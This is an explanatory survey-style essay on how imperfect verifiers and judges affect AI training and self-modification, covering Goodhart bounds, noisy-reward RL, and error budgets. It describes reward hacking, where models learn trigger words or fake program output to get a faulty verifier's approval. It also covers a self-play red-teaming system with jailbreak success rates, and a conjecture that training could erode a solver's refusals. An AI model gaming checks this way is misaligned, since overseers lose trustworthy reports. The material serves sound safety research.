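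To construct it, they choose a high score t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score. Here is the cost for c = 10, with one tail of each kind:

| Threshold t | Divergence if scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ (heavy) | Divergence if scores exceed t with probability e^(−t) (light) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

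With a heavy tail, the same gain requires less divergence as the threshold rises. Limiting the divergence limits the gain when the tail is light, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

The result also holds for language models when the reward depends only on the finished text. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are light-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence from the reference, yet their outputs are no better than the reference's on average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such models exist, but note that training does not necessarily produce one.

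Light tails alone don't guarantee a good outcome. The positive theorem also requires the error to be independent of the true value. If they are independent, both are light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty. A similar pair of theorems covers a system that keeps any output scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors bring average true value back to the reference level, while sufficiently light-tailed errors let it grow without limit.

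"Sufficiently" here means that the error's tail has to fall faster than every exponential. Suppose true value and error are independent and exponentially distributed, with means of 0.5 and 1. Raising the threshold then lifts the average true value from 0.5 to at most 1, and nearly all of the remaining score comes from error.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Most samples looked light-tailed, although one test of Starling 7B-alpha on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. Using the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results make the catastrophic case unlikely for these models, but they don't rule out rare outputs that the search missed.

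Bounded rewards prevent catastrophic Goodhart, and both a verifier's accept-or-reject verdict and the rewards in Absolute Zero are bounded. This doesn't improve the 0.41 limit, because its derivation doesn't depend on the size of the reward. The severity of harm can also be heavy-tailed, even if the reward is bounded. In that case, by the same theorem, expected harm can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence is tiny, whereas a quantilizer's expected harm is still at most 1/q times the reference's.

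### When errors depend on true value

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the positive result, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. They suspect this is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that quality declined under heavy optimisation, even though open reward models appear light-tailed. An output chosen for its high error may also have features that people dislike.

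Kwa and colleagues give an example where errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. True value follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with true values between −1 and 1 have errors with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. A very high score then almost always comes from a large error on a mediocre output, so true value approaches a limit as selection increases. They put this limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre range.

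Later work examined how much worse dependence can make things. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the tail of the error is critical. It distinguished a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) then dropped the independence assumption in two cases.

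In the first, true value and error are jointly normal, and true value varies more than error. Selecting for higher scores then keeps raising true value, whatever the correlation between the two. If error varies more, selection can lower true value. With a variance of 1 for true value, 4 for error and a covariance of −1.5, the same formula gives a slope of −0.25, so expected true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score.

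In the second case, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the outputs with the lowest true value, so true value falls to its minimum as selection increases. For one choice of parameters, outputs that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001, compared with 1 before selection. A lighter tail makes the fall faster in this example. Knowing that a verifier's errors have light tails is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, which also depends on which outputs have the largest errors.

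### Coverage and verifier accuracy

A third measure of change, the *coverage coefficient* C, lies between the other two. It averages the ratio P(x)/Q(x) over the new proposer's tasks, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm, so a few tasks that become hundreds of thousands of times likelier raise C a great deal but KL only a little. The harm probability is at most √(C·e₀). With C = 100 and e₀ at one in a million, this limit is 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for best-of-100 and 0.41 for a KL of 5 nats.

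Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed that coverage and the reward model's error together decide how much quality selection can deliver. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the reference model's outputs. In the worst case, any method falls short of a comparison policy with coverage C by at least ¼√(C·ε²). For best-of-n, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most about

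C/n + √(n·ε²)

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The first term falls with n because a larger sample is likelier to contain a good output. The second rises because it is also likelier to contain a badly overrated one. Past some n, more samples make the result worse, and a developer may not be able to tell where that point is for a given prompt.

Huang and colleagues proposed a sampling method that penalises a high C. It matches the lower limit up to a constant, and its guarantee doesn't worsen with more samples. Sampling with a KL penalty can fail to achieve this, whatever the penalty's weight. In their tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-n improved at first and then declined, but the new method did not decline.

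For yes/no verifiers, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, found an exact formula for two methods that sample until they accept an answer:

loss = transport cost × (1 − αJ)

The loss is how far a policy's accuracy falls below that of the best policy the coverage limit allows. The transport cost is the amount of probability that has to move from wrong answers to correct ones to reach that best policy. J is Youden's index, and a verifier with J = 0 removes none of the loss. α depends on the coverage limit, the reference model's accuracy and the verifier's acceptance rate.

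While the coverage limit is tight, loosening it increases the loss, because the best allowed policy improves faster than the policy selected using the verifier. As the limit loosens further, the loss may fall if the verifier is accurate enough, and it finally levels off. The formula then reduces to pf/R, with wrong answers in place of harmful tasks, which gives the same 5.3% as the fixed case for the example verifier and the proposer with p = 0.5. In tests with two Qwen3 models, the measured losses followed the predicted curve. The larger model's loss levelled off lower because more of its answers were correct to begin with.

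### A trusted reference and an enforced limit

All these bounds assume that we know e₀, the probability that a reference task is harmful and still accepted. By the rule of three, showing that e₀ is below one in a million takes about three million reference tasks with no such case. That count could still miss harm in a blind spot.

In language-model training, the reference is usually a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator takes it with a small probability because its data can't rule it out. A system identical to the imitator then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

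Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator facing an unprecedented situation. It must assign some probability to simple behaviours it has never seen. Pursuing maximum reward is often simple to describe, so switching to it adds little divergence from the imitator, however safely the people in the training data behaved. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

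Cohen and colleagues nevertheless say that KL limits keep very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference. The table shows that a reference probability of one in a million is too high for a 5-nat limit to do this. Even the token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found, with a reference probability of about e^(−1340), could appear in up to 0.4% of outputs under that limit.

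The limit on how far the selected proposer can depart from the reference also has to hold in practice. Best-of-n and quantilizers enforce their limits through the sampling procedure, whatever the scores. A KL penalty only subtracts from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it unless the developer also caps the divergence. If the selected proposer becomes the reference for another round, the developer has to measure e₀ again, because the earlier value describes the old reference.

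## What training converges to when the verifier makes mistakes

The bounds on selection limit how far a proposer can move towards harmful tasks that the verifier accepts, but we can't infer from them whether training moves it that way. That depends on how the verifier's errors enter the model's updates.

Most research on this question concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which an automatic check decides the reward for each answer. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

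1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the verifier accepts both and one wrong answer. The three accepted answers each have an advantage of 1.29, and the other five have −0.77. The update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the correct ones, so the model becomes more likely to write something similar. If the verifier accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

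### The threshold at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where this process leads when the verifier's errors are random. Take one problem, and let w be the probability that the model answers it wrongly. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability f and a correct one with probability a, so wrong answers take the place of harmful tasks in the earlier definitions. Then

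average reward: R = a(1 − w) + fw = a − Jw

standard deviation: σ = √(R(1 − R))

average advantage of correct answers minus that of wrong ones: (a − f)/σ = J/σ

The last quantity is the strength of the push towards correct answers. For small updates with learning rate η, it changes w at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) [w(1 − w)]²

The squared term makes learning slow when the model almost always or almost never solves the problem, because most groups then contain little contrast. Every factor except Youden's index, J, is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether w rises or falls. If J is positive, w falls towards zero; if J is zero, w has no tendency to move; and if J is negative, w rises until wrong answers dominate. When a model has several distinct ways of being right or wrong, a further positive factor changes the speed but not the direction.

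Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where training ends. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. With a KL penalty, w settles between the extremes, below the reference model's error rate if J is positive and above it if J is negative.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program on unit tests to get a verdict and then flipped the verdict at random with chosen probabilities. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt before training. These are the averages of five runs after 1,410 updates:

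| J | Wrong programs accepted, f | Correct programs accepted, a | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 100% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 90% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 20.8% |

Learning changes direction at J = 0, as the model predicts, but the model's predictions of speed are less accurate. It predicts that if every problem started at the average failure rate of 87%, learning at J = −0.1 would begin about fifteen times more slowly than with the perfect verifier. In fact, accuracy fell more at J = −0.1 than it rose with the perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model in the failing run wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero. They stopped training too early to test whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one.

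The equation accounts for the different results from the two verifiers with J = 0.3. At the same starting point, σ is 0.19 for the strict verifier and 0.44 for the lenient one, so learning begins about 2.3 times faster with the strict verifier. Rad and colleagues instead link the gap to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster convergence with the lenient verifier.

If the theorem applied to harmful tasks as it does to wrong programs, a filter that accepted 70% of harmful tasks and all harmless ones would still make harmful tasks rarer with every update. That requires the filter's errors to be random and the reward to depend only on its verdict.

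### How much random error training tolerates

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran similar experiments with a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The score is the average share of tests that the model's programs pass on 90 other problems, with a small deduction for answers that contain no code. It was 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 during training with correct verdicts.

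In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, the researchers made a new random draw, with a fixed probability of reversing all the verdicts for its group of answers. With three to six runs per setting, the average peak score was 0.880 when they reversed 30% of groups, 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. Reversing a whole group with probability q changes every advantage A to −A with that probability, so the average advantage is (1 − 2q)A, which keeps its sign until q reaches one half. Errors within a group lowered scores more. At a 10% error rate, peak scores were 0.891 for whole-group reversals, 0.864 for reversals of single answers and 0.854 for reversals of single tests, though the single-answer and single-test settings had only two runs each.

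A second experiment varied the two kinds of error separately. Each cell shows a peak score:

| Correct results marked wrong | 5% of wrong results marked correct | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
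| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

The score falls from 0.892 with 5% of each type of error to 0.781 with 50% of each. All the runs use the same random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and the last cell averages two runs with that seed. Clean runs with different seeds vary by about 0.01, so most of the differences in the upper left of the table could be due to chance. Peak scores also overstate performance in every setting because they are taken from the best point in each run.

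The grid can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group, the software randomly decided whether to mark every correct result wrong and, separately, whether to mark every wrong result correct. If only one of these happens, all the results get the same verdict and every advantage is zero. If both happen, every verdict is reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of any of these outcomes.

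When both error rates are 50%, J is zero and the verdicts carry no information on average, yet the score rose well above 0.487. Plesner and colleagues had left one signal intact, a penalty of 0.25 for answers without a code block. Many early answers ran out of space, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce code at all. The result is therefore compatible with the threshold Rad and colleagues found.

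Tolerance to random errors also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment that flipped the verdicts for a share of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% accuracy with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

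Rad and colleagues and Plesner and colleagues both measured whether programs were correct, not whether a model wrote or did anything harmful. They also drew most of the verifier's errors afresh each time, and Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

Two runs used a language model as the judge instead of flipped verdicts. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own ratings kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one approved more wrong ones.

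### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A judge's errors usually depend on what it reads. If it reliably approves answers containing a certain phrase, a model can learn to write that phrase. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced this kind of error by changing a verifier so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. They used it to train two models on sums of decimal numbers, a task where training with an error-free verifier raises accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

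Final accuracy depended on which word triggered acceptance. Gupta and Joshi report that OLMo3-7B reached 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model added "Certainly" and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, but with "python" it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. In cases like these, the false acceptance rate climbs towards 1 during training. Almost every answer then earns the reward, so the advantages that would have taught the model arithmetic disappear.

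Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by two properties of the trigger before training, its frequency and its *conditional advantage* (the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing it). Common triggers lead to collapse if they go with bad answers and to a plateau if they go with good ones. Rare triggers that go with bad answers tend to die out, because the correct part of the reward makes them rarer before the model learns to exploit them.

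A verifier's initial error rate does not predict these outcomes. One verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the true sum, and training reached a plateau. Another accepted only the half of that range on one side of the true sum. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse because the model learned to err on that side.

Occasionally using a correct verifier helped in some cases. Using it on one training step in ten meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases the model still learned the trigger and combined it with correct arithmetic. If a developer then stopped using the correct verifier, the model would already know how to get the faulty one to accept its answers.

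Similar failures happen with verifiers that nobody sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language-model judge in which 94% of the outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The survey also reports that one verifier's false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it checked became stronger. But some natural errors do little damage. In one study, unit tests with gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

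Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for accepted errors to spread. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let q be the wrong share of the accepted answers, and let h, g and n be the changes to the model's parameters that most increase the log-probability of accepted wrong answers, correct answers and rejected answers. The share q grows at a given moment if and only if

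(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term is positive if learning what separates correct answers from rejected ones also favours wrong answers that get accepted. The second term is never negative and, other things being equal, grows with q, so accepted errors can make further accepted errors more likely. They become less common only if the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second.

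Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record alone cannot show whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. They compared two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The verdicts, updates and trained models follow the same distribution in both, so no monitor that sees only those can distinguish the two worlds. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. Audits that check whether some accepted answers are correct can distinguish the worlds. In a language-model experiment, a correction based on partial audits reversed a decline in correctness that was not visible in the verifier's reward.

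### Tasks that are hard because the solver is reluctant

A wrong answer that gets past the verifier earns the same reward as a correct one. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward rises with task difficulty, so two valid tasks can earn it very different amounts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *absolute zero alpha zero for llm* described how this could favour harmful tasks.

A solver may fail a task because its earlier training makes it reluctant to help, for example when the task involves hacking or insecure code, or when the wording suggests a bad purpose. The reward formula doesn't distinguish reluctance from difficulty, so the proposer earns more for such tasks and writes more of them. The solver earns a reward only when it completes them, so training reduces its reluctance. The commenter feared that emergent misalignment would follow.

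This is a conjecture without experimental evidence. Under the reward formula, the proposer receives nothing if the solver always refuses a task, so it receives a high reward only for tasks that the solver sometimes refuses. Absolute Zero does leave room for the proposer to induce refusals through wording, since nothing constrains the message that accompanies an induction task.

To illustrate the argument with hypothetical numbers, suppose the solver completes harmful tasks 25% of the time, which gives the proposer a reward of 0.75, and ordinary tasks 80% of the time, which gives it 0.2. A filter for harm has a = 0.9 and f = 0.05, and 1% of the initial tasks are harmful. Each round of training multiplies each task's probability by its chance of acceptance and its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

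If the filter's errors are random, the odds of harmful to harmless tasks change each round by a factor of

(0.05 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.21

Now suppose instead that the 5% is a blind spot, so that the filter always accepts one-twentieth of the harmful tasks and always rejects the rest. The odds of blind-spot tasks to harmless ones start at about 0.0005 and change each round by a factor of

(1 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.2) = 4.2

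| Rounds of training | Odds of harmful to harmless tasks, random errors | Odds of blind-spot to harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 0.00009 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.0000008 | 2.6 |

After one round, the two cases look the same. After six, harmful tasks have almost vanished in the first case and outnumber harmless ones in the second. Youden's index (J) started at 0.85 in both cases. But with a blind spot, the first round removes every harmful task that the filter can catch. The false acceptance rate for the remaining harmful tasks is 1, so J falls to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, below the threshold that Rad and colleagues found.

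The reward for difficulty makes this happen quickly. If all accepted tasks received the same reward, blind-spot tasks would become more common only because the filter rejects a tenth of harmless ones. Their odds would grow by a factor of 1.11 a round and take 73 rounds to pass 1. With random errors, the filter divides the odds of harmful tasks by 18 each round, so they would become more common only if their reward were more than 18 times that of ordinary tasks.

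The calculation overstates the growth because it keeps the solver's success rates fixed. As the solver becomes less reluctant, harmful tasks become easier and earn the proposer less. Once the solver completes them 80% of the time, the factor falls to 1.11. By then, however, the solver has learned to do them, and the proposer earns more from other tasks that the solver is still reluctant to do. Real training algorithms also compare rewards within batches and generalise between similar tasks, so the speed of growth could differ considerably.

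### Self-RedTeam and its equilibrium guarantee

Another approach is to have the model write harmful requests on purpose and learn to handle them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a request from a dataset in which half the requests are harmful, and rewrites it to make a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender then replies without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.

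The verifier is WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender earns reward for giving harmless replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward. The harmful proposal rate is therefore high by design, and safety depends on what the model learns from the harmful requests.

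Liu and colleagues proved a guarantee for a simpler version of the game. A judge scores each reply between −1 and 1, unsafe replies score below zero, and a plain refusal scores zero. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. At a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither role can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least zero.

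The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt led to a score below zero, the attacker could push the average below zero by sending only that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

This guarantee covers prompts that never came up in training, which the bounds based on error rates can't do without further assumptions. But the theorem is about the judge's scores, so Liu and colleagues claim safety only "as judged by the reward model". Suppose WildGuard wrongly scores some kind of harmful reply as safe. The attacker then gains nothing by looking for prompts that produce such replies, and the defender gains nothing by avoiding them, so the game can reach an equilibrium in which the defender gives them every time.

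The theorem also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say may be hard to achieve exactly. The game they trained on differs from the one in the proof. Refusing a harmful request earns a positive reward instead of zero, and the attacker earns a bonus for keeping the original request's intent, so the two roles' rewards no longer sum to zero.

Both trained models started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, and their training also included ordinary conversation. The table shows how often adversarial requests succeeded in three tests.

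| Test | Before training | Trained on a fixed set of attacks | Trained by self-play | Meta's safety-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 47.8% | 25.1% | 13.8% | 22.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 67.5% |
| DAN ("Do Anything Now") | 93.7% | 45.2% | 39.6% | 53.3% |

Self-play gave the best result in all three, although the largest gain was on WildJailbreak, whose training portion supplied the starting requests. With self-play, however, the model answered only 80.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 99.2%, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.8% to 59.2%. Without private reasoning, self-play reduced the success rate of attacks on WildGuardTest to 0.6%, but the model answered only 47.0% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests.

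### The criticism of shared parameters

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) makes two objections to this method. One is that, under the theorem, a defender that refuses everything can be part of an equilibrium, as can an ideal defender that refuses only when necessary. The safety guarantee still holds, but reaching an equilibrium does not show that the model is worth using.

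Their other objection is that the attacker and defender share all their parameters, so training one role also changes the other. When an attack succeeds, the attacker's update reinforces it, while the defender's update makes it less likely to work again. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these updates conflict until the model settles into *self-consistency*, in which it writes attacks that it can already handle, so the defender wins because the attacks are weak.

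The paper shows that this interference can happen, but not that it must. To a first approximation, an update for the defender changes the attacker's expected reward in proportion to the inner product of the two roles' gradients. That product can be positive or negative, and the paper does not prove which sign it will have over a whole training run.

The experiments further support the argument. La Malfa and colleagues froze the base model and trained a separate small set of added parameters for each role. They then tested their attacker and Self-RedTeam's with 100 harmful requests against the same untrained Qwen2.5 models. At 3 billion parameters, the separate attacker succeeded 35% of the time and the Self-RedTeam attacker 18%. At 7 billion, the figures were 24% and 9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing parameters, because Self-RedTeam retrained the whole model while the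 new method trained at most a few percent as many parameters.

If stronger attackers make better defenders, the separate defenders should also perform better. At 3 billion parameters, they did better on every test with harmful requests. At 7 billion the results were mixed, and at 14 billion Self-RedTeam was better on most of the tests. The case against shared parameters is therefore stronger for small models than for large ones.

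Liu and colleagues had already noticed that sharing sometimes led their attacker to refuse to write harmful requests. They called this an emergent safety feature because it makes the trained model less useful to someone who wants it to produce attacks. They also said that training the roles separately could reduce that risk but would take more compute. The same refusals support the critics' account, since an attacker that refuses puts no pressure on the defender. A lower harmful proposal rate makes the model safer as a writer of tasks, but in this kind of training it also gives the defender less practice.

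## Risk added up over many rounds of self-modification

Training runs check thousands of tasks, and some AI systems also rewrite their own prompts, tools or parameters again and again. A verifier that is very unlikely to accept a harmful item in any one round may still be likely to accept one over a long run. Let hᵢ be the probability that the system proposes a harmful item in round i and the verifier accepts it. Then, over N rounds,

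P(at least one accepted harmful item) ≤ h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N

This is the *union bound*. If the rounds are also independent and p and f never change, every hᵢ equals pf and the exact probability is

1 − (1 − pf)^N

With p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, as for the first proposer in the fixed case, pf is 0.05%.

| Rounds | Union bound | Exact probability if rounds are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 4.9% |
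| 1,000 | 50% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 100% (the sum is 5) | 99.3% |

Only the union bound still holds when rounds depend on one another. Suppose each round in a run of 1,000 has a 0.05% chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure is 0.05% if the failures all happen in the same runs, and 50% if no run contains more than one. The 39% from the formula for independent rounds can therefore be too high or too low. Rounds of self-modification are usually dependent, because each accepted change affects what the system proposes next.

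The union bound still requires the correct hᵢ for every round. In the earlier example of a filter with a blind spot, the first round's rate was also 0.05%. Multiplying that rate by six gives 0.3%, but by the sixth round about 72% of the proposer's tasks were harmful ones that the filter always accepted.

### Spending an error budget

A developer can use the union bound in reverse by choosing a risk limit for the whole run and dividing it among the rounds. Statisticians call this *alpha-spending*. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) notes that the method works however the tests depend on one another, whereas a slightly more generous version based on the product formula requires independence.

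*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to systems that modify themselves. The system may adopt a change only after a statistical test on fresh data shows that the change improves a chosen score. The k-th test may wrongly approve a change with probability at most 0.05/(k(k + 1)). This limit is 2.5% for the first test and 0.045% for the tenth, and the limits never total more than 5%, however long the run lasts. Each limit must hold given everything that happened before the test, and the system must not be able to alter the test.

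In one experiment, a program adjusted its own settings for numerical integration over 40 rounds. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled problems, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With confirmation tests, none of 2,000 runs did, but the program needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Runs with a flat 5% limit on each test and no budget for the whole run also had no such changes, so this result supports fresh testing more than budgeting. In a separate simulation with small improvements, the budget cut the share of runs with a wrong approval from 3.95% to 0.15%, but it also cut the number of useful changes adopted per run from 1.30 to 0.32.

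Limiting the risk of a wrong approval at each decision does not keep the risk over a whole run equally low. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) let small language models edit their own prompts when no real improvement was available. Under the common rule of keeping any edit that raises the score, the models adopted 13 to 21 useless edits per run. With ZayxShawn's test they adopted almost none, but the test only guarantees at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving each useless edit. Over 40 useless edits with independent tests, the chance of at least one wrong approval could be as high as 87%.

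*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem for medical software that keeps updating. In its simulations, accuracy under simple approval rules often declined gradually over many approvals, which the paper calls bio-creep. Rules with an error budget controlled the decline and still approved most of the beneficial updates that the simple rules did.

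Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove a similar guarantee for the whole run of an agent that rewrites its own prompts, code and tools. They also find a ceiling on performance, because as an agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains become too small to be distinguished under its approval rule from measurement error and possible losses on tasks it already does well.

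All these guarantees concern a measured score, so they limit harm only to the extent that the score captures it.

### Scrivens's two demands

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asked whether a gate can keep total risk finite while a system goes on improving forever. In round n the system proposes a change to its parameters, and the gate accepts or rejects it. Let fₙ and aₙ be the gate's false and true acceptance rates in that round, with unsafe changes in place of harmful tasks. Scrivens makes two demands:

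f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … is finite

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite

The second rules out a gate that stays safe by eventually rejecting everything.

The main theorem covers gates that judge a change by features on which safe and unsafe changes overlap. Whatever set of features the gate accepts, if safe changes sometimes have them, unsafe changes sometimes do too. The gate then obeys

aₙ ≤ K·fₙ^β, for some β between 0 and 1

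The proof has three steps.

1. Let ℓ(x) be how many times likelier the features x are among safe changes than among unsafe ones. Then aₙ is the integral of ℓ(x) over the accepted features, weighted by their probability among unsafe changes.
2. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the integral of a product, splits this into two factors. One is fₙ^β. The other is K, the average of ℓ^(1/(1−β)) over unsafe changes, raised to the power 1 − β. It doesn't depend on the gate.
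3. Suppose the risk follows a power law, fₙ ≤ c/n^s with s > 1, so that its total is finite. Then aₙ ≤ K·c^β/n^(sβ). If K is finite for some β above 1/s, the exponent sβ is greater than 1 and the total of aₙ is finite as well.

The limit on aₙ, the chance of accepting a safe change in round n, shrinks more slowly than fₙ, the chance of accepting an unsafe one. But if fₙ follows a power law with a finite sum, the limit on aₙ also has a finite sum. For example, suppose the gate's decision is based on one normally distributed score, with a mean one standard deviation higher for safe changes than for unsafe ones. If fₙ = 0.1/n², the false acceptance rates sum to about 0.16. Even if every proposal were safe, the best possible gate would accept only about 1.2 of them on average over an infinite run.

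Scrivens says that pairing these demands has no precedent in research on hypothesis testing. However, Tian and Ramdas had already proved that, for normally distributed data, any power-law error schedule leads to a finite expected number of correct discoveries, and they recommended schedules that decay more slowly.

The impossibility result does not apply to such schedules. If fₙ is proportional to 1/(n ln² n), its total is finite, but the third step fails because raising fₙ to a power below 1 makes the sum infinite. In the normal example, the best gate then meets both requirements. The theorem therefore rules out only some ways of allocating the risk, and Scrivens acknowledges this exception.

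The escape depends on some features being arbitrarily strong evidence of safety. If no features are more than C times as likely among safe changes as among unsafe ones, then aₙ ≤ C·fₙ, and any finite risk budget gives a finite benefit. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for repeated statistical tests, in which the expected number of approvals is at most C times the budget. But C can be too large to set a practical limit. For a test with up to 512 plus-or-minus observations, their bound on C is 2⁵¹².

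### A million changes with a risk budget of 1

Scrivens's second main result holds for every schedule and for finite runs. Let B be the total of fₙ over N rounds, and let the *separation* Δ be the distance between the safe and unsafe means in standard deviations. For normal distributions with equal spread, the best gate divides the budget evenly, and the total of aₙ is at most

N·Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

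where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a million rounds and B = 1, the gate may accept one unsafe change in a million, so its threshold has to be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe mean. The safe mean is only one standard deviation closer, so about 87 safe changes in a million pass. A *sound* verifier never accepts an unsafe change, and if it accepts half the safe ones, it accepts 500,000.

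| Rounds | Best statistical gate, B = 1 and Δ = 1 | Sound verifier that accepts half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

Scrivens counts each accepted safe change as one improvement, whether it helps a lot or not at all.

A budget of 1 is also far from safe. If all million proposals are unsafe and the gate's errors are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to about 1% requires a budget of 0.01, and the best gate then accepts only about 2 safe changes in a million. A finite total guarantees only that the number of failures is finite and, if rounds are independent and no fₙ equals 1, that there is some chance of having none, although Scrivens says it makes the system "almost surely safe".

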